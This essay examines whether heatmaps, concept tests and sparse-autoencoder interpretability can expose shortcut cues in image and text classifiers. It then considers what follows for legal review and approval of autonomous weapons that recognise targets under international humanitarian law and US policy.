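Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only a random half were warned about possible misleading cues, which made the task harder for the rest. The table gives the median ratings.

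| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, normal model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every kind of explanation made participants who had not been warned more cautious about the shortcut model. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop in each case. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led these participants to reject the model. Those who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the normal model. Warned participants clearly rejected the shortcut model only when they saw TCAV results.

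Small differences in this table may not be meaningful. Warned participants who saw no explanations gave the shortcut model a higher median rating than the normal one, which suggests that chance or some quirk of the predictions they saw could shift a median by a point. Half of the participants also had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, and a professional auditor with more time might do better.

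Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the failure may lie more with the readers than with the explanations. They first criticise the similarity measures. In a simple test with drawings of hearts and ovals, they gave the measure for known cues random noise in place of heatmaps, and the noise scored 0.965, barely below the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps.

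They also tested a second classifier in place of the human reader. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones, and used explanations from 70 of each to teach the second classifier to tell them apart. It then judged explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps and 80–89% with influential training images. It was right 84–90% of the time with heatmaps for images of the cue's class that did not contain the cue.

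The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut, though Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive it. However, their second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same shortcut, and an auditor who does not know the shortcut cannot assemble such a collection. The result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it does not provide a way that works for unknown shortcuts.

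### Two impossibility theorems

Some obstacles would remain even if people interpreted explanations perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an image's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when the features do not interact in the model, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

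The main theorem is about using the scores to predict how the model would respond if a feature changed. If the range of possible models is even mildly rich, we cannot conclude that these predictions will be better than random guessing without strong additional assumptions about the data or the training procedure. The same limit applies to using the scores to decide whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

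A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the actual value x = 1, and compare

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, so a slight increase in the feature raises f's output and lowers g's. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a slight increase will raise or lower a model's output.

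The theorem does not cover every explanation. A plain gradient would distinguish f from g if the heatmap kept the gradient's sign, but it would describe only the effect of small changes to the input. The theorem also does not imply that users of complete and linear methods always do as badly as guessing. They can also change the feature and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari. This directly shows how the change affects the model's output for that image, but it is a test rather than an explanation.

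*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. Any fixed ranking that places one feature above the other will then be wrong about some of these models, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from model to model. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but it leaves such features tied.

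Despite this limit, an explanation can still be faithful to one particular network. But it may not apply to the next version, even if that version was trained on the same data and has the same accuracy. This could happen in practice, judging by D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, which differed only in their random seed. An authority that relied on explanations would therefore need a new one each time the supplier retrained the classifier.

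### Complex cues and several shortcuts at once

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in conditions closer to those an auditor would face, with only 1,000 images for most tasks and very few exceptions to the shortcut. They used it to sort the images by cue, and it produced usable groups for five of nine versions of their datasets. It was nearly perfect when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a small square. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on pictures of faces, only six of the 30 images SpRAy put into one of the rare groups belonged there. It failed entirely when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's sex.

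Even the successes took a lot of work. The standard clustering programs almost never gave usable results, so the researchers usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand after trying many settings and network layers. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have reproduced some of these groupings.

Some of the failures look better from an auditor's point of view. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the pictures of blond people, it often grouped by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they were looking for the cue they had chosen, but an auditor hopes to find unsuspected cues like the black bar. Delzer and Bender did not investigate whether the bar affected the network's accuracy.

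A dataset can also contain several shortcuts in different parts of the image. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare heatmaps from three networks: the classifier under audit, a network that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the hospital, and a network trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. If the heatmaps of the classifier and the attribute network overlap more than the balanced network's heatmap explains, the classifier may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

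Achara and colleagues then group the images by where this agreement occurs. In collections of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue and skin lesions, they found several distinct patterns that a single average map would have hidden. Some groups contained more errors than others, so an auditor can examine those first. But the auditor has to name the attribute in advance, so the method can only locate shortcuts that someone already suspects.

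### Images that flip the decision

A counterfactual image, which a generator alters just enough to flip the classifier's decision, may be easier to judge than a heatmap. If a smile classifier changes its answer when a watermark gets darker and the mouth stays the same, it is clearly relying on the watermark. Bender and colleagues point out that heatmaps can miss reliance on an object's size, position or colour, and cannot mark something that is absent. An ovarian follicle's stage of growth depends on its layers of cells, but the counterfactual images for a follicle classifier changed the follicle's size instead.

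Bender and colleagues use these images to repair the classifier. A teacher, who can be a person, checks whether each altered image belongs to the new class. Images that do not belong go into the training set with their original labels. The teacher must recognise the object but does not need to know the shortcut beforehand. The method also works when every training image follows the shortcut, because the generator creates the missing exceptions.

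Delzer and Bender compared methods in nine cases by their average accuracy across the combinations of label and cue. This method was best in six cases, and some explanation-based method was best in eight. On the squares with the strongest shortcut, it raised the average from 51.1% to 94.5%, while the best method without explanations reached 61.3%. But on one version of the tissue images, it did not improve the average. The comparison also favoured this method because the teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, and Bender is one of the method's developers.

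These results measure how well the methods repair a shortcut, which is easier to score than whether a person would have discovered it. They also depend heavily on the generator. When Bender and colleagues tried three older generators on tissue images from two hospitals, none raised the average above the original 55.3%, whereas their own raised it to 78.7%. Even a good generator helps only if the person sees what changed. A darker watermark is easy to see, but a slight change in sensor noise, like the traces that distinguish one scanner from another, could flip the classifier's decision even though the two pictures look the same.

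## Whether studying a network's internal mechanism does better

A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network computed from them. Even if a heatmap reassuringly marked a tank's turret, the classifier could be using the turret's outline, its paint, any dent in it or the noise of the camera's sensor, because the marked pixels contain all of these.

Mechanistic work tries to find out which cues a classifier uses by studying the numbers it computes between the image and the label. Researchers break this activity into named features, such as "grass" or "wheel". They then trace how much each feature adds to a label's score, and switch some features off to check whether the output changes as they predicted. If this worked reliably, it would support the fourth premise better than heatmaps do, because the features might include a cue that no tester had thought of.

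### Breaking activity into features

For each image, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most, but sometimes those images have little in common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, recalls a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network needs more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and these patterns overlap.

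A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a standard version. If a is the list of neuron activities for one image, the autoencoder turns it into a list h of feature strengths, usually a longer one, and then tries to rebuild a from h:

h = ReLU(W₁ᵀ(a − b) + c)

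â = W₂ᵀh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W₁, W₂, b and c. The training procedure minimises the average over all images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily to penalise them.

The penalty favors describing each image with few features. Suppose two neurons both have activity 1, and every feature direction has length 1. Using one feature per neuron takes two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. Using a single feature that points diagonally between them takes one strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the single feature has a smaller penalty. If the two neurons usually fire together on pictures of grass, the autoencoder will tend to learn one feature for grass.

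In the last layer of a classifier, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the activities, s = w·a. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the score splits into

s = w·b + Σᵢ hᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(a − â)

Feature i adds hᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, and subtracting hᵢdᵢ from the activity removes exactly that amount. The last term comes from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For earlier layers, the effect is not a simple sum, so researchers rerun the network with the feature switched off or estimate the effect from gradients.

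The features still need names. De Santis and colleagues showed a language model ten images that activated a feature and ten that did not, and asked what the first ten had in common. They treat the resulting name as "only a hypothesis". Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe how a method that considers the whole picture may mislabel a feature as "car" when it responds only to licence plates.

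### A text classifier that relied on gender

One of the clearest cases of removing a shortcut this way involves text, not images. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) studies a classifier that predicts a person's job from a short professional biography. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task, describes two datasets. In the first, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every answer right using gender alone. The second is balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

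Marks and colleagues traced the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. Many simply detected gendered pronouns or names. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies, and they switched it off because they judged that it probably contributed to the shortcut. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", which are evidence about the job itself.

In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), after this method removed the gender features, the classifier named the right job for 88.5% of people overall and 76.0% in the worst of the four groups. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. On balanced data, a classifier that used only gender would score 50%, 0% and 100% on these three measures. *Decoding Dark Matter* also reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy with autoencoders specialised for rare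 concepts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* selects the features with less computation and gets similar accuracy with fewer of them.

The researchers already knew about the gender cue, so they did not discover an unsuspected shortcut. But a person reading the list of features could see that the classifier used gender without needing biographies of male nurses, which is an advantage over any method that searches for exceptions. In the tank example, a feature for clear sky might appear in the list even if every picture fit the pattern.

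Gender is also an easy cue to recognise, since a feature that responds to "she" and "her" almost certainly represents gender. It would be much harder to identify a feature that represents the noise pattern of one scanner.

### Removing background features from CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues applied a similar idea to images in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). They studied versions of CLIP built as vision transformers, whose many attention heads gather information from different patches of the picture. Each head adds a contribution directly to CLIP's final description of the image, so an experimenter can set one contribution to zero and leave the others unchanged.

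To find out what each head does, they used TextSpan, a procedure that looks for phrases matching the head's output. Some phrases, such as "Image with a seagull", are easy to interpret, but others, such as "Image with holographic retro gaming aesthetics", are less helpful. They then zeroed selected heads and tested CLIP on the waterbird and landbird pictures. This weakened CLIP's association between bird type and background without retraining. Again, they knew the cue in advance, because the dataset was built to test for it.

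*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) objects that a person has to label every head and that it is often unclear what a head encodes. In the bird pictures, it found internal states that encode the association between a background and a type of bird, rather than the background alone. Someone who reads only the label "water" can't tell whether a head encodes the background or that association. Deleting the model's representation of the background may also remove knowledge that the model needs for another task.

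In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) warn that a shortcut removed from inside a network can re-emerge through other internal circuits, and they remove it from the input instead. Their method represents a picture as a sum of simple elements, such as short edges at various angles, and calculates how much each element contributed to the classifier's decision. The user then deletes the elements that make up the shortcut before the picture reaches the classifier. This seems best suited to artefacts that look distinctive. It would be harder to use on a forest background, which shares most of its edges and colours with legitimate objects.

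### Searching for cues that nobody listed

The fourth premise requires more than removing a known cue. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced, comes closer to a search for unknown ones. For each neuron k, it collects a set E of image patches that activate the neuron strongly and averages their CLIP embeddings:

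ϑₖ = (1/|E|) Σ F(x), summed over the patches x in E

where F(x) is CLIP's embedding of patch x. In experiments on ImageNet, 30 patches per neuron were enough for a stable average. Because CLIP also embeds text, a user can type "ruler" and find the neurons whose averages are most similar to that word.

To audit a classifier with SemanticLens, people write one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. For melanoma, the valid list can follow dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists and labels it valid, spurious or unexpected. A separate calculation measures how much each neuron contributed to a decision.

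The "unexpected" category matters most here because it could reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected. TCAV can test only the concepts a user supplies, but SemanticLens also identifies neurons that match none of them, and a person can then inspect those neurons' patches. Finding a shortcut this way depends on CLIP putting the neuron in the right category. A neuron that responded to one scanner's noise might produce 30 patches of ordinary-looking skin, which CLIP could easily match to a valid concept.

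*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) does not need a list. It uses a language model to fill the blanks in a sentence and an image generator to draw the completed sentence, adjusting the words until the pictures strongly activate a chosen label or internal feature. A second model captions 50 of these pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. In one network, none of the five most active features for "dog sled" included a sled, but people had already marked all five as spurious in an earlier dataset.

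Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to repair two classifiers. They picked out the images that best matched the words, treated those images as a group on which each classifier might fail, and retrained it to do well on whichever group it handled worst. One classifier recognised blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with few blond men, and the other told waterbirds from landbirds.

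| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Birds, worst group | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Retrained with groups from DEXTER | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Retrained with groups labelled by people | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

The groups from DEXTER worked about as well as human labels. DEXTER is "data-free" when it searches for words, but the repair needed images that included the exceptions. Both cues are also standard test cases that the researchers already knew. In a further test, people rated DEXTER's reports on age classifiers about 4 out of 5. They had been told about the biases in the data, so their ratings don't show that a reader would have discovered anything.

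The method was also worse at activating spurious features, which matter most to an auditor. It scored 63.0 out of 100 on these, compared with 87.9 on features that people had marked as legitimate. It can reveal only what the generator can draw and the language model can describe, so it would probably miss most traces of a sensor.

### Testing the features against baselines

Trust in any of these methods depends partly on whether the internal features mean what their names suggest. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder features with attributes that people had marked in pictures, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. It allows up to three features to match one attribute, because autoencoders often split a concept across several features.

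Trained autoencoders clearly beat both an untrained autoencoder and random activity, so the features are not just patterns that people read into noise. But every type of autoencoder scored well below a simple classifier trained directly to predict each attribute from the same network's output, so the features missed some of the information the network had about the attributes. One popular measure of quality hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from random activity, and another gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

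A feature can also match an attribute by coincidence. If striped birds mostly live in reeds, a feature for reeds will look like a feature for stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, then calculated

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Here Δ(added) is the average change in the features matched to an attribute that the edit added, and Δ(removed) is the same for an attribute that it removed. The score is high when features switch on as their attribute appears and off as it disappears. For one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better, up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. An auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best match would be making the same mistake as someone who chose a classifier by its held-out accuracy, and could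 end up with less reliable names for the features.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a feature's description predicts when the feature will fire. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with the feature's strength on each patch, and asked it to describe the feature. The model then used this description to predict the feature's strength on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

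Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The same autoencoders rebuilt 89–99% of the variance in the networks' activity, so accurate rebuilding did not make the features easy to describe. Other measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with this score and with each other. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a control, the score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to about zero. But they accept the captions lose visual detail, so some low scores may reflect poor captions rather than poor features.

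Cammarata is much more optimistic, and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that such percentages depend on what counts as a neuron responding to "one thing". If he is right, engineers could build classifiers whose neurons people can read without an autoencoder. That would make shortcuts easier to find, but a classifier could still use a readable grass neuron to recognise cows.

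Two leading research groups have scaled back their aims for explaining how networks work. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards directly solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proven difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity. These decisions mainly concern large language models, and a small image classifier may be easier to explain. They are still a reason not to base policy on the assumption that complete explanations will be available soon.

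### Switching off a feature is an experiment

These methods depend on tests to distinguish correct explanations from merely plausible ones, although people who demand explanation often present it as an alternative to testing. Marks and colleagues switched off gender features, then tested the resulting classifier on balanced data. Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cue from each written report to the image generator's prompt and confirmed that the classifier responded more strongly.

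A defender of explanation can accept this and reply that access to a network's internals makes new experiments possible. An experimenter can switch off the "female" feature in a classifier even if she has no biographies of male nurses. She can also use the list of features to choose which experiments to run, which helps when there are a million combinations of conditions to try. These are good reasons to look inside a network, especially when the data contain no exceptions to a suspected shortcut. But they support adding explanation to testing, and the strong conclusion holds only if explanation does something that testing cannot.

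Internal experiments also have some of the weaknesses of external ones. Deleting a feature can put a network into a state that no real image would produce, much as a blank square can. Shortcuts can substitute for one another, as in the invented classifier with eight cues, so switching off one internal feature may not change the answer even when the network uses that feature.

### Deciding which features are shortcuts

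Nothing inside the biography classifier shows that "nurse" is a legitimate cue and "she" is not. Marks and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew what the job title was supposed to depend on. SemanticLens makes this reliance on human knowledge explicit by having people list valid and spurious concepts. If a tank classifier had a feature for a dent, even a perfect account of its computation would not show whether other tanks of that type have the dent.

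Testing requires knowledge of the world too, since a tester has to know the correct labels and choose the conditions. An explanation can also help people use what they already know. A dermatologist can apply her knowledge of moles if she sees that the classifier has a feature for rulers, but not if she sees only an accuracy figure.

This reply works well for features that an expert recognises, but less well for unfamiliar ones, which may be shortcuts or real discoveries. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. An auditor who rejected every concept that human players did not already use would have discarded these. With randomised data collection, the auditor does not have to recognise a cue or judge whether it is legitimate.

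### What a partial explanation leaves out

Even if people named every feature correctly and judged it wisely, a shortcut could remain in the part of the network that the features do not cover. For example, suppose the activity a has length 10 and the autoencoder rebuilds all but 1% of its squared length, so the error a − â has length 1. If the weights w have length 5 and point in the same direction as the error, the unexplained part adds 5 points to the score, which could easily decide the answer.

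An error in a random direction would usually matter much less. But training pushes the weights towards anything that predicts the label, so a faint cue that predicts it well can have a large effect. The usual methods also discard small and rare features to keep the list manageable. De Santis and colleagues drop features that rarely fire, as long as this lowers a measure of the network's performance by no more than about 1%. Marks and colleagues keep only features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Either method could miss a shortcut that affects one image in a thousand.

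No finite test can rule out every shortcut, so it is unfair to require an explanation to do so. But this doesn't support the strong conclusion that good tests can never justify trust. If only a complete explanation could justify trust, nobody could yet trust any large network, and if a partial explanation is enough, it is hard to see why good tests could never be.

A more constructive reply is to build a new classifier that can use only approved features. Any features that the explanation of the old network missed would then matter less, because the new classifier could not use them directly. De Santis and colleagues built similar classifiers by extracting features from a trained network, naming them, training detectors for the named concepts, and basing the final decision on a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. With about five concepts accounting for 95% of the total contribution to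 a label's score, accuracy was 73.7% on birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. It was 72.8% against 79.4% on skin lesions, and 72.2% against 76.2% on ImageNet.

A buyer might well accept such a loss to get a classifier that shows the basis for its predictions in terms people can read. In one case, the classifier misclassified a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

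But the detectors can pass on more information than their names suggest. When De Santis and colleagues let each decision on the bird images use ten or more concepts, replacing the concept names with random words gave similar accuracy. They also acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a detector learned its concept as intended or through a spurious correlation. A detector for "webbed feet" could be responding to the water around the bird, and testing this would require pictures of webbed feet on dry land.

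## What follows for approving weapons that recognise targets

Nobody can yet list every cue that a large network uses, and a classifier built from named features may still rely on something the names do not cover. An official must therefore approve or reject a weapon on incomplete evidence. How much the gaps matter depends partly on what she must legally establish.

### What a legal review must establish

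Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

Two prohibitions matter most for a weapon that recognises targets. The first bans the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that a state cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The second bans indiscriminate attacks, which an army can carry out even with a lawful weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the rule about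 weapons covers all the normal or expected circumstances of use, while the rule about attacks covers the circumstances of one attack. For example, a commander would break the second rule by sending an autonomous weapon after troop carriers in an area where she should expect civilian vehicles to set it off.

A shortcut could lead to either violation. Suppose a recogniser relies on desert ground and works well in one desert but fails in towns. If the army expects to fight in towns, the reviewer should reject the weapon or restrict it to that desert. If she restricts it and a commander uses it in a town anyway, the attack may be unlawful even though the approval was sound.

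States must also repeat the review when a change alters what the weapon does. Retraining a recogniser can be such a change, since D'Amour and colleagues found that separately trained copies of one network could behave differently despite having the same benchmark score.

The ICRC paper covers weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention, but not software that only helps people choose targets. A shortcut can also mislead people who use such software, although they have a chance to notice the mistake.

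### The US directive and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires realistic tests showing that a weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and must stop or request an operator's input if it cannot. Developers must test again after changing the system. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not require an explanation of each decision.

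Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their expert group, dated 18 December, is a provisional draft of what an agreement might contain. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It also includes a provision for states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, through testing, including realistic simulations, and training for commanders and operators. Another provides for measures against bias in datasets. The draft does not use the words "explain" or "predict", though anticipating a weapon's effects is much the same as predicting them.

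A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records that the group had adopted its final report by consensus, leaving open the legal form of the set of elements in it. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

The November talks did not produce a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the US and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures would be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. For now, each state largely decides for itself what evidence its reviewers need.

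### The case for refusing opaque weapons

The ICRC recommends a stricter rule, a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the strike, so she must judge before activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful. If she cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC says, using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

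Shortcuts strengthen this argument because they can mislead a commander about what a weapon responds to. Suppose she believes that its recogniser responds to the shape of a rocket launcher, so she checks the area for civilian objects with a similar shape before activating the weapon. If the recogniser actually responds to tarpaulins, she has checked for the wrong objects. She also cannot work out from an error rate measured elsewhere which tarpaulin-covered farm trucks in the area are in danger.

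Explanation is also useful after an attack. If a weapon hits a bus, investigators need to know whether the cause was a faulty fuse or a cue that every copy of the software will respond to. No approval test can answer that question in advance. The ICRC cites such post-attack duties as one reason for wanting weapons that a reviewer can understand, and the UN draft also requires states to investigate incidents.

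The ICRC paper uses "explain" broadly. It compares an autonomous weapon with a precision-guided bomb, whose user should know whether it steers by GPS or by laser because an enemy can send false GPS signals or block a laser with smoke. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon should know how its sensors and algorithms process what they measure, and whether darkness, weather or countermeasures affect them. An army could learn much of this by testing the weapon at night, in rain and in smoke, without examining the network's internal workings.

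The paper also varies in whether it calls for people to be able to explain the weapon's output or its effects. If tests and limits on use made an opaque recogniser's effects predictable enough, a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would allow it, but a ban on unexplained outputs would not. The ICRC is sceptical of statistical evidence in at least one case. It doubts that a commander could reasonably use probability distributions to anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, whose members' interactions can produce new behaviour.

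Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability, which concerns what a system will do, from understandability, which concerns why. How much of each is appropriate depends on the system, the mission, the environment and the person who needs it, since a tester, a commander and an investigator have different questions. The report treats both as vital, but it does not conclude that states should ban every weapon whose decisions nobody can explain.

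### The case for relying on performance

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, London argues, checking that a treatment works can matter more than explaining it. A convincing theory can even do harm if it makes people less willing to test. London would restrict medical AI to the specific tasks it has been validated for.

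Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, questions the demand for interpretability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that the concept is unclear, and that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve by other means. On this view, a reviewer who wants to prevent strikes on civilian trucks could test the weapon on civilian trucks.

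Refusing an opaque weapon can also do harm, because the army will use another weapon instead. If a recogniser made half as many mistakes as soldiers looking at the same scenes, rejecting it for its opacity would probably lead to more civilian deaths. This is the strongest argument for London's position as applied to weapons. It depends on a fair comparison, though, and the ICRC adds that an army may have a duty to choose a different weapon if that would allow a person to intervene or give civilians a warning.

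Regulators can accept a drug without knowing how it works because a trial assigns patients to it at random, which breaks the link between the treatment and everything else that affects recovery. Held-out accuracy is more like a report that one clinic's patients improved while taking the drug, so the comparison with drugs does not justify trusting it. The equivalent of a drug trial would be a test that randomises when and where each vehicle appears.

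Other machines may be a better comparison than drugs. ICRC (2019) notes that industry standards for aircraft autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability, reliability and operating limits, but it does not list a requirement to explain each decision.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects a premise the two sides often share, that an accurate model must be opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one would make the model unnecessary. In one example, the heatmap for the correct label, Siberian husky, looks almost the same as the heatmap for an absurd one, flute. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes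 decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

This proposal is hard to object to where such a model exists. Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones concerns tables of meaningful data, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, rather than pixels. For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of the picture with parts of training pictures and shows the matches behind its label. A user might see that a bird's head resembles the head of a known sparrow.

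A vehicle recogniser of this kind could show that it matched a turret with a turret. That would make gross errors, such as a match between two patches of grass, easier to spot. But the network still computes the resemblance from learned features, so it might match two turrets because of paint or sensor noise. A reviewer might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable model, as with De Santis and colleagues' classifiers, but she would have to run the same tests on it as on an opaque one.

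### Where weapons differ from drugs

A drug company can usually recruit patients with the disease it wants to treat, but an army has limited access to enemy vehicles. It may have a few captured ones, photographs from parades and images from a small number of satellites or drones, while it can freely photograph its own vehicles and civilian trucks. Images of the two groups therefore come from different sources, which is the same problem that made the COVID-19 detectors unreliable. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. They often leave out the very old or the very ill, and regulators then approve the drug with less certainty about those patients. The analogy with drug approval therefore holds in principle, but the evidence for a weapon will usually be worse.

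The analogy with drug trials fails more clearly once an opponent can respond. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without studying the trial for gaps, but an enemy who learns that a recogniser needs open ground can park under trees or put a decoy in the open. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) warned that image recognition is brittle and that opponents can manipulate it with countermeasures. Average accuracy under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to accuracy under the conditions an enemy would select, as Xiao and colleagues showed with worst-case backgrounds.

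Weapons also differ from drugs in who bears the harm. A patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope of a benefit, and her doctor can stop the treatment if it goes wrong, whereas a civilian in a truck has agreed to no risk and gains nothing from the weapon's high average accuracy. Regulators can keep learning about a drug after approval because doctors report side effects, but an army may never find out what it hit behind enemy lines. A shortcut may also make every copy of the weapon repeat the same error on every civilian object that shares the cue.

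Some civilian objects are at risk even if the recogniser has not learned a shortcut. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. A recogniser that applied the intended rule perfectly would identify both as trucks, but whether a truck is a lawful target depends on its use. Neither testing for shortcuts nor explaining the network would solve this. The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

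### A reviewer and a rocket launcher

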